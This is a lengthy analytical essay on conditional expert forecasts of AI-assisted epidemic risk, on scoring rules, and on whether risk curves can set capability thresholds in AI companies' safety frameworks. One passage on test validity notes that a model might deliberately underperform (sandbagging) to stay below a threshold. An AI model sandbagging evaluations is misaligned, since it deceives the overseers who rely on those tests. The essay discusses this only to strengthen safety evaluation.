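The direction of the changes is easier to judge. The risk curve sloped upwards for superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and most respondents had expected the LLMs to help more than they did. Most should therefore have lowered their forecasts, but only 40% did.

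Some of the 30 who changed nothing may have had good reasons. A quarter of the original respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and someone who thinks novices will hardly ever start an outbreak has little room to lower the estimate when novices do badly. Others may have thought that models from 2025 are a poor guide to the danger in 2028. That view is harder to reconcile with the group's other answers, since the median forecaster expected only 11% of novices with LLMs to succeed even in 2030.

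The result may not have been the main reason for the changes. If surprise at the trial had driven most of them, one would expect fewer changes among the people who had predicted its result most accurately. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 most accurate, and six of them (40%) lowered their outbreak forecasts, as did 20 of the other 50 (also 40%). However, the numbers are small, and even these 15 may have been surprised, since ten of them were superforecasters, whose median forecast for the LLM group was 16%.

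The respondents had also seen each other's forecasts by the time they answered again. Someone at 3% who saw that the median was 0.3% had a reason to come down even if they learned nothing from the trial, and someone at 0.001% had a reason to go up, which may explain some of the nine increases. The range of forecasts became notably narrower, as it would if people had moved towards one another. Because respondents could reasonably learn from each other's forecasts as well as from the trial result, they could depart from their plans without breaking the rule.

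Researchers could separate the effect of the trial result from the effect of seeing other people's forecasts by asking for a new forecast after showing each one. They would also need to publish what each forecaster said they would think after a result of about 5% and what they thought when it came. Parry and colleagues report only the medians and the number of people who moved in each direction.

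They report that people cut their forecasts of whether novices could complete a full virus-making protocol much more than they cut their outbreak forecasts. That makes sense, because the trial measured something close to the protocol, while an outbreak can also start with a professional's accident or a skilled attacker. People could therefore have taken the trial seriously and still changed their outbreak forecasts only slightly.

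### The virology test and a different panel

A weaker check compares forecasts from two panels. In the earlier biology study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel put the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if a model matched the best virology team, which o3 had done by April 2025. Active Site didn't contact the institute about its trial until August, so the panel that forecast the trial gave its baseline after the condition had been met. If that panel had shared the earlier panel's views and known about o3, its median should have been near 1.5%. The median was 0.3%, and three quarters of the panel's members gave 1% or less.

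The most obvious explanation is that the panels had different members. The trial panel had a larger share of superforecasters, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because superforecasters and experts gave similar answers in the earlier study. The institute may have happened to recruit more sceptics the second time. When opinions range as widely as they did in the trial panel, the median depends heavily on who agrees to take part.

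The two panels also defined the harm differently, which makes the gap harder to explain. The earlier panel counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, while the trial panel also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion in damage. A wider definition should produce a higher forecast, so with identical definitions the trial panel's figure would probably have been even further below 1.5%.

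Some of the trial panel may not have known about the o3 finding. The institute published it in July 2025, at most a short time before the survey, and Parry and colleagues don't mention telling the panel about it. Biosecurity experts had probably heard, but a generalist or a working virologist could easily have missed it. Anyone who missed it had no reason to raise their forecast.

Others may have known about the safeguards and trusted them. The earlier panel thought that safeguards combined with DNA screening would remove most of the added risk from a related capability, and AI companies have since built filters for questions about weapons. A forecaster who expected these filters to work could have accepted the 1.5% figure for a model without safeguards and still given a much lower baseline.

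The pass may also have changed forecasters' opinion of the test. According to METR, o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Forecasters who had expected such a result only in the 2030s might have concluded that the test was easier for models than they had thought, and that passing it indicated less danger. If so, they had learned something beyond the fact of the pass and were right to depart from their earlier answer.

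The least flattering explanation is that forecasters never seriously expected to adopt the 1.5% figure. People may name a high figure when a survey asks them to imagine an alarming capability, then return to their usual view when they read about that capability in the news. Laboratory experiments give this explanation only limited support, since participants tended to underreact to imagined evidence rather than overreact.

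Nothing published so far shows which of these explanations matters most. The institute could rule out several by telling the 68 people in the earlier study about o3 and asking them for the same forecast again. Until then, the gap between the panels is weak evidence that forecasters don't update as they said they would, but it is a good reason not to announce that experts now put the risk at 1.5%.

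### Scoring a forecast that has a condition

Comparing plans with later forecasts shows whether people are consistent, but checking whether they are right requires a score based on what happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that a good scoring rule has to be "proper", which means forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they really believe. The platform's scores build on the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A logarithmic score closer to zero is better. Someone who gave an epidemic a 1.5% chance scores ln 0.985, or −0.015, if there is no epidemic, and ln 0.015, or −4.2, if there is one.

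Metaculus asks conditional questions in pairs. A forecaster answers one question on the assumption that a "parent" event happens and another on the assumption that it doesn't. In the launch example, from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), the parent event was Microsoft's search engine Bing reaching 5% of the market by March 2024. The community gave Google's owner, Alphabet, a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if Bing did, and a 44% chance if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the answer whose assumption comes true and annuls the other, as it does with any question whose key assumption turns out to be false.

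Annulment can look like a way of letting forecasters off, but scoring both answers would be worse. Suppose the platform scored "the risk of an epidemic if a model passes" even when no model had passed. Forecasters would then get the best expected score by reporting P(H), the baseline, and the question would no longer measure what it asks about. With annulment, a forecaster who answers q can expect a score of

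P(pass) × [P(H|pass) × ln q + (1 − P(H|pass)) × ln(1 − q)]

The part in square brackets is highest when q equals P(H|pass), whatever the chance of a pass. Refunds cause trouble in the markets that Dynomight criticises because those markets' prices decide which option goes ahead. Forecasts on a platform don't normally affect whether a model passes a test, so the problem doesn't arise.

The chance of a pass affects how much effort the question is worth to a forecaster. If they think a pass has a 2% chance, a careless answer worsens their expected score only a fiftieth as much as it would on an ordinary question. Scoring therefore gives forecasters the least reason to think about results they consider unlikely, though the answers about those results may matter most to a safety policy.

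Graded questions help with this. If a researcher asks about every possible range of results in a repeat of Active Site's trial, the result must fall in one of them if the trial takes place, so each forecaster gets at least one score. But someone still has to run the trial, and according to METR, the 2025 one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

Even when a condition is met, forecasts of a rare harm are hard to judge by their scores. Suppose a model passes, one forecaster puts the risk of an epidemic in 2028 at 1.5% and another at 0.3%, and no epidemic occurs that year. The second forecaster scores better by 0.012, which is almost no evidence about who was right. If the true yearly risk were 1.5%, it would take roughly 250 such years before the scores could be expected to favour the first forecaster by odds of 20 to 1. If it were 0.3%, it would take more than 400 years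 to favour the second by the same odds. Metaculus warns that a score on a single question means little and that only totals over many questions are interesting.

Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, which makes very small risks even harder to score. The quarter of Parry and colleagues' respondents who put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less would have to enter a figure at least 20 times as high. A forecaster who thinks that a pass would raise the risk from 0.01% to 0.1% would have to enter 0.1% both times, so the record would not show the tenfold increase.

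Some questions may never produce a useful score. Metaculus hosts a series based on the study by McCaslin and colleagues, with four pairs that each link the study's question about extinction before 2100 to an earlier event. The series runs until July 2100, and if extinction does occur, the forecasters who predicted it are unlikely to be alive to receive a score.

Conditional forecasting in general is much easier to score. For its *Conditional Cup* (2023), Metaculus planned to release a new conditional pair each week for 14 months, about 60 in total. Such a contest can identify people who are good at judging how one event changes the probability of another, though skill with ordinary news may not carry over to epidemics.

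Researchers could use the same approach for the early steps between a test result and a harm. For example, they could ask what share of novices will complete the core tasks in the next trial if the models they use beat all earlier ones on the virology test. METR proposes running trials about twice a year, so such questions could resolve within months. A good record on them would show that a forecaster understands how test scores translate into laboratory skill. It would not show whether the forecaster can predict how many of the people who gain that skill would try to start an epidemic, and forecasters disagree about that at least as much as they do about the skill itself.

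## Whether conditional forecasts can justify where a threshold is placed

It could take centuries to learn whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the better forecast of a yearly epidemic risk, but a developer with a finished model has to decide soon whether to release it. One way to use the forecasts in the meantime is to ask a panel for a risk curve, choose a risk tolerance, and put the capability threshold where the curve reaches that level. A risk tolerance is the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept, such as a 1% chance a year of a major outbreak.

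The argument for placing a threshold this way has five premises:

1. Someone with the authority to do so has set the risk tolerance.
2. The risk curve gives the risk that releasing the model would cause.
3. The curve is accurate enough for the decision.
4. The test measures the capability that matters.
5. One curve can stand for a panel whose members disagree.

If all five are true, the threshold should be the test result at which the curve meets the tolerance. A higher threshold would allow models that are too risky, and a lower one would restrict models whose risk the decision-maker accepts.

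### From the trial's risk curve to a threshold

On the median risk curve from Parry and colleagues, the risk of a major outbreak is 0.3% if the novice success rate in a repeat of Active Site's laboratory trial is 5%, 0.7% if it is 25%, and 1.3% if it is 50%.

Between the first two points, risk rises by 0.4 percentage points as success rises by 20, or 0.02 points of risk per point of success. A tolerance of 0.5% is 0.2 points above the start of the curve, so the curve reaches it after another 10 points of success, at 15%. Between 25% and 50% success, risk rises by 0.024 points per point of success. A tolerance of 1% is 0.3 points above the risk at 25% success, so the curve reaches it after another 12.5 points of success, at 37.5%.

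The straight lines between the points are only a convenience. If all one knows is that more success never means less risk, the curve could reach 0.5% anywhere between 5% and 25% success, and 1% anywhere between 25% and 50%. Other assumptions move the threshold much further:

| Assumption | Threshold for a tolerance of 0.5% | Threshold for a tolerance of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecaster's curve | 15% | 37.5% |
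| Forecaster at the panel's upper quartile | Already exceeded | 5% |
| Forecaster at the panel's lower quartile | Never reached | Never reached |
| Safeguards remove half of the increase | 25% | 67% |
| The LLMs cause only half of the increase | 25% | 67% |
| Both of the last two | 42% | Never reached |

The text of Parry and colleagues' write-up gives quartiles only for the baseline risk (0.005% and 1%), so the table assumes that forecasters at the quartiles would raise their estimates in the same proportions as the median forecaster. Under this assumption, the upper curve runs from 1% to 4.3% and the lower one from 0.005% to 0.02%. If the lower-quartile forecaster instead added the same number of percentage points as the median forecaster, the thresholds would be 29% and just under 50%.

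The discounts in the last three rows are invented and apply only to risk above 0.3%. For example, if safeguards remove half of the increase, 25% success adds 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.4, for a total risk of 0.5%. The figures for 67% success extend the curve beyond the results that the forecasters considered.

With a tolerance of 0.5%, the threshold could be a level that models reached in 2025 or one that no model could ever reach.

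### Who sets the tolerance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies for SaferAI. No company had stated a risk tolerance that could be marked on a risk curve, because none combined a probability with a severity. None documented how it had decided what risk to accept. Some did give a severity. xAI's policy referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's to death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law on frontier AI similarly sets a limit, which Jackson and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion. These definitions identify the harms that matter but do not specify what probability of those harms is acceptable.

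A company could easily add a probability, but it's less clear why anyone else should accept its choice. The company earns money from a release, while most of the people an epidemic would kill have no say in the decision to release. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that a threshold's legitimacy depends partly on whether outsiders see the process as independent and can contest it.

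The best reply is that every threshold already implies a tolerance for risk. A company that requires stronger safeguards only once 25% of novices succeed is accepting, just below that point, a risk of a major outbreak that the median forecaster puts at 0.7%. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that companies without a stated tolerance still define acceptable risk through the safeguards they choose, which makes the choice hard for outsiders to examine. So a risk curve can reveal an unannounced tolerance, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to set one, and at present this premise is false.

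Whoever sets the tolerance also has to decide whether it covers the total outbreak risk or only the risk that AI adds. The forecasters put the risk at 0.3% even if the trial showed no benefit from LLMs, so a tolerance of 0.5% for the total leaves only 0.2 percentage points for AI. A total tolerance of 0.2% would be impossible to meet even with a model that gave novices no help. If the 0.5% covers only what AI adds, the total can rise to 0.8%, and the threshold moves from 15% to 29%.

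A tolerance for added risk then has to be divided among developers. Five companies that each allow themselves 0.1 points could together add 0.5. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Each release would add little risk beyond that of existing models, even as the total kept growing. A regulator could set a combined limit for all developers, which no single company can do.

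### What a release would add to the risk

Parry and colleagues' forecasters estimated the risk in a world where the repeated trial had produced a certain result. Part of the increase in their estimates may come from what the result would tell them about the pace of AI progress, as in the chess example. A developer who withholds one model doesn't slow the rest of the field by much, so the curve probably overstates how much risk the release itself would add. Nobody has measured by how much, so the table's discount of one half could be far too large or too small.

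The curve could also be too high or too low depending on what the forecasters assumed about safeguards. If they pictured attackers using unprotected models, like some of the models in the trial, the curve is too high for a company that sells access to a well-protected model. If they already allowed for safeguards, lowering the curve to account for them would count the same protection twice, and the original curve would be too low for a company that publishes its weights.

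Adjusting for safeguards can move the threshold more than any other factor. In the earlier biology study by Williams and colleagues, a package of protected models, private weights and DNA screening cut the increase over the baseline from 0.95 points to 0.1. If safeguards had the same effect on the trial's curve, a tolerance of 0.5% would put the threshold at 87.5% novice success. But a single company couldn't claim the whole reduction for its own release, because the package also depended on other developers and on governments.

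Researchers can fix this premise by asking the causal question directly and specifying the safeguards and the form of release. But the answers, though the most relevant to a release decision, are also the hardest to check. A platform can in principle score an ordinary conditional forecast once a model passes the test, but nobody will ever observe a world in which the LLMs gained laboratory skills while everything else stayed as expected.

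### How accurate the curve has to be

Engineers can check flood models against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models have no comparable record, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened, and waiting for one would defeat the models' purpose. Forecasts of nearer events aren't reassuring either. The median forecaster on this panel expected about five times as many novices with LLMs to succeed in the 2025 trial as actually succeeded.

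An imperfect forecast can still support the right decision, because the decision depends only on whether the risk is above or below the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 1% and the success rate in the repeated trial is 5%. The median forecast is then 0.3%, and the true risk would have to be more than three times as high to change the decision. At a 35% success rate, the forecast is 0.94%, and a true risk about 6% higher than that would change the decision. A rough curve can therefore support decisions about results far from the crossing point. It is least useful at the crossing point, which is where it is used to place the threshold.

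A cautious decision-maker could add a safety margin, for example by treating a tolerance of 1% as 0.5%. This moves the threshold from 37.5% to 15%. Halving a tolerance of 0.5% gives 0.25%, which is below the starting point of the curve, so no result would be acceptable. Applying the margin to the added risk makes more sense. But the right margin depends on how wrong the forecasts tend to be, and there is no record to estimate that from.

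A related problem came up at Jackson and colleagues' workshop. Models that build up the risk from attack scenarios cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so they tend to give a lower bound, whereas someone setting a threshold needs an upper bound. A panel that estimates the total risk in one step doesn't have this particular bias, because its members can allow for routes that nobody has listed, though they may not do so accurately.

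### What the trial measures

Active Site's novices worked with adeno-associated virus, which doesn't cause disease in people, in a laboratory that gave them all the materials. An attacker would need a dangerous virus and would have to obtain the materials without getting caught. Parry and colleagues report that most of their respondents thought success in the trial correlated strongly with the ability to construct an influenza virus. Because this is the panel's own opinion, it isn't independent evidence that the panel's curve is right.

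An imperfect test weakens the argument less than one might expect, because forecasters who distrust the test will vary their risk estimates less with its results. In the median forecasts, a tenfold rise in novice success, from 5% to 50%, raises the forecast risk only about fourfold, which already reflects doubts about the test.

This reply weakens once the threshold has consequences. A developer who faces expensive safeguards at 15% has a reason to keep the result at 14%. It could give the novices less help with prompting, or train the model to do badly on the three core tasks while its other biological skills improve. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging among the risks the company is still learning to test for. The forecasters estimated what a 14% result would mean if nobody had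 tried to produce it. Independent testers and tasks that change from one trial to the next would help keep that estimate valid, though changing the tasks also makes the old curve harder to apply.

Even when everyone is honest, chance can put a result on the wrong side of a threshold. If 12 of 77 novices succeeded, the observed rate would be 15.6%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 25%. On the median curve, that range corresponds to a risk of 0.4% to 0.7%. In a test of this size, a model that raised the true success rate to 20% would have about a 13% chance of scoring below a threshold of 15%.

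The premise is harder to defend for tests further from any harm. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggested is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they would be.

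A forecaster asked to estimate the risk of an epidemic at a perplexity of 0.69 would have almost nothing to go on except the general pace of progress. Companies also measure perplexity on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity, so Pachocki wants to combine it with other measures. Perplexity may still be a practical way to agree on a pause because it's easy to measure, but plotting risk against it would add little.

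### Whose curve to use

The quartile rows in the table show how much the threshold depends on which forecasters are asked. A forecaster at the upper quartile would say that the 2025 models had already reached a threshold based on a 1% tolerance, while one at the lower quartile would see no reason for a threshold at all. The median curve describes neither view and, like the average in the Cybench workshop, depends on who took part.

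A decision-maker can reply that they need a single number, and that a median at least keeps a few extreme answers from determining that number. But a median also ignores how worried the worried members are, whereas an average takes this into account.

If three people's curves matched the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile in the table, their average would be 1.45 times the median at every point. Using that average would move the thresholds from 15% to 7% and from 37.5% to 24%. An even more cautious rule would require three quarters of the panel to put the risk below the tolerance. For a tolerance of 1%, that gives a threshold of 5%.

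A decision-maker can't choose between these rules on statistical grounds, because the choice depends on how much to worry about a minority of the panel that may be right. Whoever has the authority to set the tolerance should also choose the rule, and should do so before the panel answers. Otherwise the decision-maker could pick whichever rule gives the preferred threshold.

### How researchers would use the numbers

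Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, recommend that a company state how much risk it would accept, use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it makes decisions. They argue that risk limits are more principled, but capabilities are easier to measure reliably. They think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits, and that risk estimates should play a more direct role if they become more reliable.

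This fits the trial example fairly well. A company could use the curve to rule out a threshold of 50%, which would imply a risk above 1%, without claiming that the curve distinguishes between 15% and 20%. The recommendation leaves open how much weight the estimates should get relative to other evidence, such as the judgement of the staff who ran the test. If they get very little, the stated tolerance will have little effect on where the threshold is placed.

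SaferAI wants capability thresholds tied more closely to risk. In the approach that Stelling and colleagues use as their standard, a company states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. It then sets a measurable safeguard requirement for each capability threshold and uses a risk model to show that meeting the requirement keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance. For example, a company might require that jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time once a model passes a certain biology test. If it can't meet the requirement, it pauses. The main attraction of this approach is that an outsider could check every step, but the link between the test and the risk still depends on elicited numbers. SaferAI's own researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures from their cyberattack models.

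Jackson and colleagues also propose using a Bayesian network to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a risk limit. The network can include defences as well as attackers' abilities, and its output could trigger a pause or an audit. It can also represent dependencies that SaferAI's simpler multiplication leaves out, but it requires many more estimates. An outcome that depends on eight yes-or-no factors needs a probability for each of 256 combinations. Standard networks also can't represent feedback loops, such as defenders responding to attacks and attackers then adapting.

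Holden Karnofsky, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), would not wait for any of this to mature. Like Painter, he favours if-then commitments, and he treats the early versions as provisional triggers that companies can refine as they learn more. On this view, a company can set a threshold of 15% novice success without deriving it from a risk curve, as long as it has a plausible account of how the capability could lead to harm and is willing to revise the number. This avoids false precision, but a company under commercial pressure may find reasons only to loosen the threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time, and note that without a record of each change and the reason for it, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision was justified.

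Some critics think the forecasts are too weak to act on at all. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are no comparable past events from which to estimate the probability of extinction from AI and no tested theory from which to derive it, so the forecasts are subjective guesses whose precision misleads policymakers. Stelling and colleagues report a similar doubt at Cohere, which declined to cover several risks in its policy, including models that replicate themselves, partly because it considered the studies of their likelihood methodologically immature.

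The objection is weaker for epidemics than for extinction, because forecasters can use records of laboratory accidents, counts of trained biologists and the results of controlled trials. But there is hardly any data on how many of the people newly able to start an epidemic would try. The critics are right that a curve based on so little data shouldn't be used to set a threshold to within a few points. But this doesn't justify Cohere's response of leaving such harms out of its policy, which treats an unknown risk as if it had been shown to be negligible.

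### The grounds that companies and the EU give

Most companies' capability thresholds mark levels that would pose severe risk, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so a threshold is a claim about risk even when nobody has estimated the risk. Stelling and colleagues found little explicit support for such claims in the 12 policies they assessed. No company justified in advance the claim that its thresholds and safeguards would keep the remaining risk within a stated tolerance. Eight of the policies scored 10% or less for quantifying their capability thresholds, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Even a policy that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation.

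SaferAI took the criteria from its own proposal for AI risk management, and it helped write the policy of G42, one of the companies it assessed. The scores therefore reflect SaferAI's view of what a good policy contains, but readers can check for themselves whether a policy states a probability. The assessment also came before the companies revised their policies in 2026.

The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describe kinds of capability. "High" means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could open unprecedented ones. The framework applies these thresholds to three areas, including biology and chemistry. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra, citing internal evaluations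 and expert assessments.

By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. Its reason, given in *Path to Astra*, was that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This is much more specific than "meaningful uplift", but it describes what the model can do, not how much more likely a major attack has become.

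OpenAI's rules were also changing that year. In a separate document on its compliance with Californian and EU requirements, published in May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that framework. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered a starting point for safety standards that all developers would share. Its stated aim is again to limit capability, in this case how capable AI becomes relative to people.

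Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and one stated aim was to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The current version requires Risk Reports and provides for outside reviewers to examine them. According to Anthropic's changelog, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers since April 29. These arrangements make the company's reasoning easier to challenge, but the biological threshold still depends on the judgement of Anthropic's staff.

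Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels, and on April 17, 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. Its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025), but these can rest entirely on judgement, without a stated risk tolerance. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the critical levels corresponded to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but the framework defined neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". The company expressly set no criteria for accepting the risk that a model pursues goals of its own, because it considered the levels for that risk exploratory.

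The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring probabilities. Jackson and colleagues note that signatories commit to modelling and estimating systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but that the Code doesn't define these methods and experts haven't reached a consensus on what they are. Signatories can give their estimates in words or numbers, and they define their levels of risk in terms of what models can do. A company could therefore comply without asking forecasters for probabilities.

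The three companies and the Code do not use an elicited probability of harm in any of the grounds described here. Companies may still consult such forecasts when they make decisions. But placing a threshold where a risk curve meets a tolerance remains a proposal, and the published reasons for existing thresholds are expert judgements about capabilities.

### Uses that need less accuracy

Forecasts can be useful for decisions that don't depend on the exact level of risk, such as choosing which tests to run. If a panel overestimates every risk by a factor of ten, the relative risks don't change, so it still ranks the tests by them in the same order. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about risk models, which may differ on the expected damage but not on which of several measures would help most.

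The comparison has to come from one panel answering questions with the same definition of harm. For example, Williams and colleagues' experts gave 1.5% for a pass on the virology test, while Parry and colleagues' panel gave 0.7% for 25% novice success. These figures don't show that the written test is more alarming, and few biologists would expect good written answers to matter more than demonstrated laboratory success.

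An early warning is a test result that triggers more testing, well before a company has to add safeguards or stop. A false alarm costs some time and money, so the warning can be set low without much precision, but it must be low enough to leave time to react. Suppose trials take place every six months and novice success can rise by 10 percentage points between them. A company with a threshold of 37.5% then needs a warning at 27.5% or below. If the threshold is 15%, the warning has to be at 5%, which is about the success rate in the 2025 trial, so the company should be preparing its safeguards now.

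Forecasts can also help a company choose safeguards. When the same people estimate the risk with and without a safeguard, many of their errors, such as a wrong guess about the number of attackers, affect both estimates equally. In Williams and colleagues' study, the package of safeguards cut the estimated risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, or by about two thirds. If every estimate were ten times too high, the percentage reduction would be the same, and a company could still compare the package with an alternative that costs about as much.

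It is harder to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost, because that depends on the level of risk. The package would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year if the experts' figures are right, and 85 if they are ten times too high. Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. A panel's estimates may be good enough to tell which of two monitoring systems is better, but not whether either is worth that expense.

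The least demanding use of conditional forecasts is to record, before a test, which results would change a decision. Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute partly because it wanted forecasters to state in advance how different results of its trial would change their view of the risk. A company could do the same with its own staff and outside experts. If they agree beforehand that 25% novice success would call for stronger safeguards, they can't easily decide afterwards that 25% was never important. This works even if their probabilities are inaccurate, because the purpose is to hold people to their reasoning.

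Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested recording the assumptions behind each estimate, the evidence for them, and how confident the experts are. They also suggested revisiting the estimates when something relevant changes, such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. For the laboratory trial, the list of assumptions might include the safeguards on public models, the rules on buying synthetic DNA, and the number of people thought likely to attempt an attack. If the company later raises its threshold from 15% to 30%, outsiders can check whether an assumption has changed or the company simply wanted to release the model.
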